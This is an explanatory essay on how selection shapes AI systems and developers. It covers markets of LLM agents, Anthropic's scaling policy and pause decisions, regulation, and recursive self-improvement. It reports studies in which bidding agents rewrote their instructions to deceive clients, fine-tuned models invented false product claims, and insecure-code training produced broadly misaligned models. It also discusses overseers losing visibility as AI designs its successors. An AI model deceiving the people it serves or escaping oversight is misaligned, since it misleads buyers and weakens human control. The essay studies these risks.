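After 25 rounds, the charge still favored shorter answers. The average agent wrote 160 tokens an answer and still lost 60 units a round, so agents that wrote even less would have continued to become more common.

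### What the rewriting did by itself

The condition without selection had no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of others, also picked at random. A steady change here could come from the rewriting but not from success in a market, so this condition isolates the transmission term of the Price equation.

Accuracy in this condition still rose from 38 to 67 percent, though the rise wasn't statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for running twelve tests, which increases the chance of a false positive. The correction raised the p-value from 0.039, which would have passed the usual test, to 0.117. But with only ten runs, a real effect could easily miss the threshold, and a rise of 29 points is too large to ignore. One possible explanation is that Claude tends to add instructions about care and clarity when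 it rewrites a prompt, much as Nettle's singers simplified songs while passing them on.

In the market with fines, accuracy rose by 57 points from its starting level but finished only 27 points above the condition without selection, so up to 30 points of the improvement might have happened anyway. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell by 27 points from the start but finished 57 points below the condition without selection, so selection may have counteracted a tendency for the rewriting to raise accuracy. Both differences from the condition without selection were statistically significant.

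Agents facing fines also wrote more than they had at first, but not significantly more than agents under no selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues don't attribute the increase to the market.

The comparison isn't exact, because the market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents a round on average, compared with two in the condition without selection. Prompts in the market with fines were therefore rewritten less often, so rewriting probably contributed less than 29 points to its improvement.

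The experiment used one model and one kind of arithmetic. The researchers designed the mutation step themselves and used a pilot to adjust its wording, the population size and the number of rounds. They chose arithmetic because other researchers had already shown that writing out the working helps, so anyone who knew this could have predicted the collapse. The experiment shows that selecting for one trait will also change a trait linked to it, even if nobody intends this, but it can't show how many such links nobody has noticed.

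Links between traits can also be easier to break in software than in animals. The agents' only tool was for submitting answers. With a calculator, an agent that wrote out no reasoning would probably have been accurate too, and penalizing token use would have done little harm. Pilgrim and colleagues compare their useless, low-token agents to the selfish systems Hendrycks predicted, though no agent was pursuing an interest of its own.

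### Selection, retraining and self-revision

Other experiments have made language models compete, but "evolution" refers to several different processes in them. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let the most successful players of a game pass on their strategies. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models on the messages that simulated audiences preferred. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had each bidding agent rewrite its own instructions. Those agents were cited earlier as evidence that deception can be advantageous.

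| Experiment | What varied | What passed to the next version | What produced the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | System prompts | A rewritten copy of a successful agent's prompt | Selection, and perhaps a bias in the rewriting |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Strategies in a game | Survivors' strategies, offered as advice | Selection and deliberate revision together |
| El and Zou | Two messages from one model | The same model's weights, adjusted | Retraining |
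| Ying and colleagues | Each agent's instructions before and after a bid | The agent's own revised instructions | Self-revision |

In the game that Vallinder and Hughes used, twelve agents each start with 10 units of a resource and meet in pairs. One gives away as much as it likes, and the other receives double that amount. Everybody gains if everybody gives, but each agent does better for itself by keeping what it has. Before deciding, the giver learns how generous its partner was in its last turn as giver, so a reputation for generosity can benefit an agent. After 12 rounds, the richer half survive and six new agents replace the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own.

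Over ten generations, agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, while those running on GPT-4o became less generous and those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little. The outcome also depended on how generous the first generation was. Claude populations succeeded in three of five runs. The first generation gave away an average of 50 to 54 percent of its resources in those three runs, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed.

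These models are long out of date, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting result is that the same survival rule led to cooperation in some populations and not in others. But the agents knew the rules, including that only the best-performing half would survive, so they could plan for them. Vallinder and Hughes also could not rule out that new Claude agents tended to write more generous strategies than the ones they had read. A condition without selection would have helped settle this.

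### What the audiences rewarded

In El and Zou's experiment, a small open model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, and 20 customers simulated by GPT-4o mini chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. They did the same with election statements and social media posts. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

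No model lineages competed, so the selection term for models is zero. The audience chose among messages, and training changed the model that had written them.

In most cases, harmful content became more common. Many of the increases were small in absolute terms, even when they were large as percentages. After the first kind of training, the share of the Qwen model's pitches that misrepresented the product rose by 57 percent, from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. On 1,024 test products, that is a rise from about nine misleading pitches to about fifteen. In this case, the pitches became less honest even though the training had hardly made them more popular.

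The clearest trade-off was in Qwen's social media posts. After the second kind of training, Qwen beat its original version in 57.5 percent of contests, but the share of its posts containing false information rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent. The same training made the other model, Llama, more popular and reduced its share of posts containing false information from 7.78 to 5.53 percent.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by facts such as age and income instead of by short biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections again increased on average. But false information in election statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly, so a different audience can produce different side effects.

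These traits were also probably rewarded. For example, a product description for a watch case didn't mention its material, but the trained model advertised "soft and flexible silicone", perhaps because customers like specific details. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't tell that the silicone was invented. They may well have rewarded the false claim without wanting to be misled. A correlated trait, by contrast, can spread even if it does nothing to attract customers, as inaccuracy did in the arithmetic market. Better-informed customers could stop rewarding invented details, but breaking the link between brevity and error would take a different price or a different model.

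### Agents that were already lying

Ying and colleagues had two agents compete for a contract in each of 50 scenarios. Each agent knew its own true abilities and costs, but the client, played by GPT-4o, saw only what the bidders said. Afterwards each agent reviewed the contest and rewrote its instructions once.

Most of the deception was present before this process, although the paper says it emerged through it. Even without permission to deceive, the agents included at least one falsehood in 84 to 94 percent of their first bids, compared with 90 to 98 percent after the revision. The share of their statements that contained falsehoods rose more clearly, for example from 64 to 78 percent for GPT-5.

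The agents also won far more often after revising their instructions, but it is unclear how much of this was due to deception. In the version that allowed deception, the Qwen agent's win rate rose from 12 to 56 percent, while its false claims per contest fell slightly, from 3.88 to 3.82. The agent may just have learned to write better bids. Agents that the researchers steered towards honesty could also win, and one running on Gemini won every contest, though it still made some false claims. When agents used their revised strategies in nine new scenarios, those steered towards deception generally did better than those steered towards honesty.

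Ying and colleagues call deception an evolutionarily stable strategy. In biology, that means a strategy that rare alternatives can't displace once most of a population uses it. Testing their claim would require competing lineages, which the experiment didn't have.

### Links inside the models

The arithmetic market used a link that researchers already understood, but a discovery from 2025 suggests that models contain much stranger ones. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes how Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of code with security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give toxic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect, which the researchers called emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and in a Qwen model built for coding.

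Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material, so learning to write flawed code was not enough to cause it. The models may have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant gives people dangerous code without a good reason, and then applied it elsewhere.

Later research found that the effect is broad but uneven. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report that some questions bring out much worse answers than others, and that a model's internal activity before the narrow training partly predicts which questions do so. The training also shifted that activity in similar ways for the questions it covered and for unrelated ones, which would help explain why the behaviours change together.

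Zhang and colleagues then varied the training schedule to try to teach the narrow task without the wider damage. They found no strong runs that learned the task equally well and gave better answers elsewhere. El and Zou cite other work in which penalizing a model for departing from the original model's answers reduced the misalignment but also lowered performance.

These experiments involve training, not selection among models, but they show how the covariance that selection needs could arise in a population. Suppose many developers fine-tune the same model on code of varying quality. If poor code makes some versions both insecure and hostile, the two traits will occur together across the population. If the market then favoured the insecure versions for an unrelated reason, such as speed, hostility would spread too. Nobody has yet shown this happening in a real market.

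### When buyers can check

Real buyers pay for tokens, directly or through a subscription, so developers have a reason to make answers shorter. But most buyers wouldn't keep a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that poor performers are less likely to succeed where somebody checks the work, but point out that in other fields checking is impossible or people don't bother.

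Their figures give a rough idea of how much checking it takes. If a market charged agents one unit per token and fined them for errors that buyers caught, a careful agent that writes 443 tokens and is right 94 percent of the time would pay 283 units more per answer for tokens than a hasty one that writes 160 tokens and is right 10 percent of the time. But the careful agent would make 84 fewer errors in every hundred answers. With a fine of 500 units per error, it would do better only if buyers caught more than about two-thirds of errors. With a fine of 5,000, catching about one in fifteen would be enough. Pilgrim and colleagues propose testing markets that price both traits, but haven't yet done so.

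Selection is therefore unlikely to ruin accuracy where errors are obvious or expensive, as when software fails its tests or a payment goes to the wrong account. The risk is greater where errors are discovered late or never, as when a buyer reads a summary but not the documents it summarizes.

In El and Zou's test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56 percent. But the participants never received a product, so they couldn't check the descriptions against it. A customer who buys a case described as silicone and finds that it's made of something else can return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou expect that real users might punish invented claims in ways that simulated users can't.

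However, checking a model's accuracy does not protect buyers from its other flaws. A company that buys a coding assistant can easily run the code to see whether it works, but insecure code often works too. Unless the company also looks for security flaws, a model that writes insecure code can pass every test, and any other behaviour that tends to accompany insecure code can get through with it.

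## Does competition between developers limit their choices?

A developer could hold back its coding model until it had found and fixed security flaws, but its rivals might release theirs in the meantime. Hendrycks expects less scrupulous developers to outcompete careful ones in this way, whatever the careful ones want. This claim is about selection among companies, which economists were debating long before chatbots were sold.

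### Profit without a plan

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) argued that markets can select for profitable behaviour whatever firms intend. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they had picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. They were lucky, though an observer might credit them with foresight. If someone moved the stations to another road, the pattern of traffic would change even though no traveller had changed course.

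His business example works the same way. In it, wages rise, and every employer tells a researcher that he hasn't adjusted his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour now have lower costs and survive more often, so the average firm comes to use less labour. In the Price equation, the selection term accounts for this whole change, and the transmission term is zero.

In Alchian's account, a firm survives if it makes a positive profit, which is a much weaker condition than making the greatest possible profit. It only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone runs slowly. So if every AI developer spent an extra three months on safety testing, none would fall behind the others.

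He also warned against reading too much into survival. Suppose two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its players are tied again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. A firm's long success could be similar luck, and nobody can judge that without knowing how many firms started. With only a handful of leading AI developers, it is very hard to tell whether a survivor's policies helped it.

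The economist Edith Penrose attacked the biological analogy in 1952. Her main objection, as Levallois recounts in *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, was that it leaves out conscious decisions, above all the search for profit. Penrose also argued that firms try to adapt their surroundings to their own purposes, as a company does when it lobbies for a law. She disliked how the analogy made business outcomes seem inevitable, and cited John D. Rockefeller, who had called the growth of a large business "merely a survival of the fittest".

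Alchian never denied that firms plan. He began with chance alone and then added purposeful behavior, mainly imitation. Firms copy whatever seems to have worked for others, and an imperfect copy may turn out to be an improvement. He therefore compared imitation to heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profits to natural selection. Penrose later became more sympathetic to evolutionary thinking in economics, but her objection still applies to any developer that describes the AI race as a force no company can resist.

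Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed a fuller theory in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). Their counterpart to the gene is the routine, a firm's settled way of hiring, setting prices or deciding when a product is ready, for example. Routines outlast the people who devised them. Firms with profitable routines expand, so those routines govern a growing share of the industry. When profits fall too low, a firm searches for better routines, often by copying a rival. The theory therefore includes both selection and planning, and acquired improvements are inherited, as in Lo and Zhao's Lamarckian case.

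### When market selection is weak

Competition hurts cautious firms less when their industry is more profitable. In a hypothetical industry where ordinary firms earn a profit of 3 percent a year on their capital, cautious firms that spend 5 percent on safety lose 2 percent a year and eventually close. If ordinary firms earn 30 percent instead, cautious ones still earn 25 percent. When both kinds reinvest all their profits, an ordinary firm grows faster, but after ten years it is only about one and a half times as big as a cautious firm that started at the same size. Ten years is plenty of time for an accident, a new law or a change in customers' tastes to reverse that advantage.

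Pilgrim and colleagues' arithmetic market is an extreme case of harsh competition. When tokens cost money, about two of the twenty agents went bankrupt each round, and an average of 1.3 of the twenty founding lineages survived after 25 rounds. When the program instead removed two agents at random each round, an average of 6.7 survived.

Nothing like this happens among the few companies that build frontier models, the most capable ones. With so few companies, chance events such as a lawsuit or a quarrel among executives can matter more than any policy. Google can fund AI from its advertising business, while OpenAI and Anthropic have raised tens of billions of dollars from investors. A company with that much money can survive several bad years.

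A young developer that can't yet pay for its next training run out of profits needs investors to believe that it will be among the winners. If it falls behind, they may stop funding it long before it runs out of customers, so selection through investment could be much faster than selection through bankruptcy.

In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. These employees are well placed to know how their managers think, but they describe pressure on decisions, and a company can give in to such pressure even if it would have survived resisting it.

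### Anthropic's two decisions

Anthropic is the best test case because it publicly promised to be cautious and later withdrew that promise. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. The company promised to pause development and release if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready.

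According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the promise originally had an exception only for an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a clearly bad actor. The second version widened the exception to any case in which a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic's stated reason is close to Hendrycks's argument. If one developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the field's pace, and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

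Anthropic's managers foresaw a danger and changed the policy, although no rival had driven the cautious company out of the market. Penrose thought biology left out this kind of conscious decision. Expected competition can evidently limit a developer's commitments even when the developer survives.

Competition was also only part of the explanation. In a post about the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds had proved ambiguous because tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. It also cited an anti-regulatory political climate and safeguards that no single company could put in place. The research organisation RAND had judged that RAND's own top security standard, meant to stop the world's most capable hackers, was "currently not possible".

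Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but replaced the old promise with a narrower one. It would delay a highly capable model if it clearly led the field and could not yet make a strong case that the risk was contained, or if all its close competitors could make such a case and Anthropic had not matched their precautions. Neither condition is met in a close race that includes even one careless developer.

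Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down anyway, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that it had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart; it would be about half of a three-month lead.

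Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, think the effect on the technology will be much smaller. In their model, the median delay to dangerous capabilities is two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considers that estimate slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one training run, but its other research continued. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose such a public pretence.

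The delay is evidence against the claim that competition prevents developers from slowing down at all, but it is weak evidence about whether they could slow down substantially. If waiting six weeks sets progress back by only a few days, Anthropic may have given up very little. Customers and investors have also had no time to react.

### Who counts as the careful one?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, uses rough numbers to make the case for continuing. If a company thinks the chance of things going well is about 80 percent if it builds advanced AI quickly and about 60 percent if anyone else does, stopping alone looks like a bad choice.

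The problem is that the company makes both estimates itself. If each of five developers believes it is the safest, all five will keep developing AI, and at least four will be wrong about being the safest. Outsiders could not tell from the resulting race whether the companies were sincere.

Some critics already reject Anthropic's self-assessment. On 18 November 2026, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to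 develop faster. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Such criticism assumes that Anthropic has a choice, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest versions of the argument that competition limits developers' choices.

Williams and Freund are more forgiving. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest, weaker policy to a stronger one the company would not follow. But they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

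Their worry follows from Alchian's point about imitation. After Anthropic published its first policy, eleven other companies adopted similar ones, so a cautious routine spread without any company going bankrupt. Looser routines can also spread by imitation.

Amodei tries to get rival companies to imitate responsible practices. When a recruit joins because of such a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies nearly always become more interested in it. He calls this a "race to the top" and admits that it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both. Mowshowitz believes Anthropic's safety standards are too low, and if so, spreading them doesn't justify the added speed.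 Amodei's evidence comes from his own recruiting, and nobody has measured how much the rival companies changed.

### How rules change what survives

Alchian's example of the loafing runners suggests why a rule can preserve a safety measure that one company can't keep up alone. If the measure costs each developer $50 million a year and customers never notice it, a developer that skips it gains $50 million a year on its rivals. A rule that binds every developer removes that advantage if breaking it costs more than $50 million a year on average.

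American rules on frontier AI are recent, and most don't require a particular level of safety. The table is based on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) and Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

| Rule | Timing | Main demands on large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
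| New York's RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | In force from the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Voluntary; six companies have agreed to form safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December |

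The fines alone won't change much. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, and its duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The laws are more likely to work by letting other people see what developers do. When a firm employs an auditor, invoice programs that report their mistakes have an advantage, and auditing the industry may give the same advantage to developers that report theirs. Customers, investors and courts can penalize a developer for ignoring its own framework only if they know what the framework contains and whether the developer followed it.

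The White House accord is legally weaker because its promises are voluntary, so a company can break them without breaking the law. But all six companies in the accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have accepted the same deadline, so each can see whether the others meet it and has less excuse to wait.

These rules also support Penrose's point that firms change their surroundings. Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary policies like its own helped inform the California and New York laws and the European Union's code of practice for AI. One company's routine has thus become a legal duty for its competitors. A company could use the same influence to keep rules weak, and lawmakers who copy an industry's existing habits may require little more than the industry already does.

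Other laws make coordination harder. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, because such agreements usually hurt customers. The Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September 2026, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI amounted to an illegal agreement. The allegation is unproven, but it gives executives a reason to avoid discussing a joint slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support, and he asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

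A company that delays its own model, as Anthropic did, avoids most of this legal risk but bears the whole cost. Companies that agree to delay together share the cost but may end up in court. A government that orders the delay removes both problems within its own territory, but it can't bind foreign developers in the same way. Amodei estimates that Chinese models are rarely more than six to twelve months behind American ones. Lifland and his colleagues think that making the risks very small would mean slowing development for many years, far longer than that lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. *Pacing the Frontier* likewise asked the US government to support an international effort.

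### If firms and states need people less

Public rules can restrain companies only while governments have reasons to listen to the public. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that AI could weaken those reasons even if no system seizes power or disobeys its owner.

One argument starts from the fact that economies and states have depended on people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. This gives people leverage besides voting, because they can bargain, strike, emigrate or refuse to cooperate. If AI does most of the work, firms that replace people will tend to outcompete those that don't, and governments may come to collect most of their revenue from AI companies. Institutions would then have much less practical need to keep people content.

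The changes could reinforce each other. Companies that no longer depend on workers could spend their profits on lobbying for rules that suit them. A government that relies on those companies for revenue would find it hard to refuse. Media made largely by AI might persuade people that the result is fair. Each step could look sensible to the managers and officials who take it, as in Hendrycks's example of an advertising company that gradually stops checking its AI's work.

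The main objection is that people don't need to be useful to be powerful. They could still own the companies, vote, and have their own AI systems to advise and argue for them. Pensioners in many democracies do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and stayed one after oil began to pay for much of its public spending. If AI systems reliably do what people ask, the public might even become better at noticing when an institution stops serving it.

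These examples are encouraging, but in each of them the state still depends on a large working population. Nobody has seen a democracy in which hardly anyone's work was needed. Share ownership is also very unequal, so control through ownership could leave most people with little say. People would have to rely on their votes for influence much more than they do now.

How far this goes depends on competition between states as well as between firms. A state that spends generously on citizens who produce little may grow more slowly than one that puts everything into data centres and weapons. But states seldom disappear because they are a little less efficient than their neighbours, and rich ones can afford to be quite generous. They would have much less room for generosity if they expected a war, or if a rival's lead in AI grew so fast that no one could catch up later.

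## What changes when AI systems design their successors?

A country's or company's lead in AI could grow quickly if AI systems did most of the work of building better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. So far, people have controlled AI development by making new variants and deciding which ones to keep. As AI systems take over making the variants, people's control comes to depend on deciding which ones to keep.

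### How far this has gone

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, study its research from the inside for 11 weeks between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team examined test scores for released and unreleased models, reviewed data on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

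The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it gives a speed-up of about 1.9 times. The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 if other developers' models are included. METR's team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't fully check any of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

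If overall progress has doubled, researchers must have sped up by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, puts their speed-up at roughly tenfold. She works at METR but took no part in the study. She starts from the fact that models improve through both bigger training runs and better methods. Suppose each had supplied half of the earlier progress, and training runs kept growing at the same rate. Methods would then have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace grows with the square root of labour, so tripling it through labour alone takes nine times as much labour.

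Cotra allows for uncertainty at each step and gets a range of four to nine times. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers speed up has a strong reason to give them more computing power for experiments. METR was confident that training runs had not grown fast enough to explain the acceleration, but experiments are a separate use of computers. In the formula Tadepalli uses, progress in methods is proportional to

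labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

Doubling progress through labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour, but only twice as much if research computing also doubles. When Tadepalli counts the extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. If that is right, people's decisions about buying and allocating computers still drive a large part of the acceleration.

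### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the baseline pace. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

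On 2 November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Eight days later it amended the filing again to say it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of its current models.

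Acting on expectations makes sense here because test scores show a speed-up only after the research behind it is done. Anthropic admitted in the filing that it had recognized an earlier significant acceleration only afterwards. But the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much faster it expected progress to become or when. Its statement is good evidence of what its managers expect, but weaker evidence that the pace has already doubled. A company selling shares also has mixed reasons to make such a statement, since it is warning investors of a risk while telling them that its research is going very well.

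Some people at METR think Anthropic's models may have crossed the threshold earlier. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version, but the gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July, though it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations lean towards thinking the models had not yet crossed it.

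### What people still decide

This does not mean that Claude designs its successors alone. Anthropic's policy also sets the threshold at a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company says Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, does not seem close to doing that.

People still decide what to research, when to start a large training run and which model to release, as Amodei showed by postponing Anthropic's next run. They also pay for the computers. Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases come to about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure.

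A paper by researchers in China sorts AI systems into five levels of self-improvement. At the lower levels, people lead most of the development, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026). Anthropic seems to be somewhere between that and full automation, and it may soon automate more of the work. Mowshowitz cites a forecast, based on extending a trend in Anthropic's internal data, that Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but a trend over a year or two is a weak basis for such a precise date.

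People may also lose the ability to judge what they are deciding about, even if they keep the right to decide. Anthropic warns in its filing that it "may lose visibility across certain processes". To address this, its policy includes a plan to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Managers would then depend on AI for much of what they know about the AI systems they approve.

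### A tree of programs

Harris built his April 2026 model around this division of labour. AI systems propose their successors, and people decide how much computing power each line gets. The model works as follows:

1. It starts with a single program, the root.
2. Each program proposes successors, with probabilities that depend only on the program itself. People can't set these probabilities.
3. People allot computing resources to each program's descendants. The amount is the program's fitness.
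4. The successors run and propose successors of their own.

Fitness here is a growth factor, so a fitness of 2 means that a program's descendants get twice the resources it had. A successor's resources are therefore

parent's resources × parent's fitness × probability of that successor.

Suppose the root program has 1 unit of resources and a fitness of 2. It proposes program B 70 percent of the time and program C 30 percent of the time, so B receives 1.4 units and C receives 0.6. If people then give B a fitness of 1 and C a fitness of 3, B's successors get 1.4 units and C's get 1.8. C's line now has more resources than B's, although the root proposed C less than half as often as B.

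The branches never rejoin, and no lineage returns to an earlier design. By contrast, biologists usually assume that DNA mutations are small and reversible, so a population can settle into a stable mix of types. An AI system might design a successor that has little in common with itself. The number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Nearly all would crash or do nothing, but Harris thinks enough would work for lineages to keep reaching new designs.

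### A line's long-run growth

Next year's budget is a poor guide to which line will prevail. To measure long-run success, Harris defines a program's lineage exponent. Start with one unit of program *n*, and let *Zₙ*(*s*) be the total resources of its descendants after *s* generations. The lineage exponent is the value that

*Zₙ*(*s*)^(1/*s*)

approaches as *s* grows. It is the line's average growth factor per generation.

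The average is geometric, so bad generations lower it heavily. A line whose fitness alternates between 1 and 4 has an ordinary average of 2.5 but multiplies by only 4 every two generations, or 2 per generation. A line with a steady fitness of 2.1 multiplies by 4.41 in the same time and eventually takes over. Some lines have no exponent, because their good and bad periods keep getting longer and the average never settles on a value.

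A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because every program in the descendant's line is also in the ancestor's. When every program has an exponent, one whose exponent is lower than the root's may leave many descendants for a while, but their share of the population shrinks towards zero.

A program that does excellent work but designs poor successors can lose to a mediocre program that designs good ones. Biologists call a related effect "survival of the flattest", in which a very fit type loses to a less fit one because most of its mutant offspring do badly, while the other type's mutants do nearly as well as their parents. Experiments with viruses have confirmed this effect. In AI, selection can likewise favour skill at designing successors, even if people allocate resources based on something else. Selection can also preserve a lineage through a weak generation, as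 the Darwin Gödel Machine did by keeping agents that scored lower than their parents.

### Why fitness need not rise

Always giving more computing power to better programs may not produce better programs, and the Price equation shows why. If the trait is fitness itself, the selection term is the variance of fitness divided by average fitness. This is never negative, so selection can't lower average fitness. But bad design can, through the transmission term, which measures how successors differ in fitness from the programs that designed them.

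In the example, the average fitness of B and C, weighted by their resources, is 1.6. If both copied themselves, the average would rise to about 2.1, because C gains a larger share. If B copied itself but C proposed successors with a fitness of only 0.5, the average would fall to about 0.7, even though people had backed the better program.

In the extreme case, each program proposes exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than the program that designed it. People then have no alternative to fund, so fitness can fall towards zero. A capable system could design something worse than itself because doing a job well and designing a program that does it well are different skills, and because a successor could have a flaw that neither its designer nor any person notices before it runs.

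Harris first considers a mild safeguard, in which every program has at least a minimum chance, *η*, of proposing a successor at least as fit as itself. If *η* is 10 percent and the highest fitness any program can reach is 3, this guarantees only that the long-run growth factor is at least 0.3. At that rate, a line would lose 70 percent of its resources every generation. Average fitness might also rise and fall forever.

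### Locked copies

Harris solves the problem with a stronger condition called locking, under which every program has at least a chance *η* of leaving an exact copy that will only ever produce more exact copies, all with the same fitness. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness approaches the highest level any program can reach, and almost the whole population ends up close to that level.

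Suppose the limit is 3 and *η* is 10 percent. The proof puts all locked programs with a fitness above 2.9 in one group and all other programs in a second group. Locked programs only copy themselves, so the first group grows by a factor of more than 2.9 each generation. In the second group, a program with a fitness of 2.9 or less adds at most 2.9 successors to its own group. A program with a higher fitness sends at least a tenth of its successors to the locked group, so it adds at most 0.9 × 3, or 2.7, to its own. The locked group therefore outgrows the rest and takes over. The same argument works for any cut-off closer to 3.

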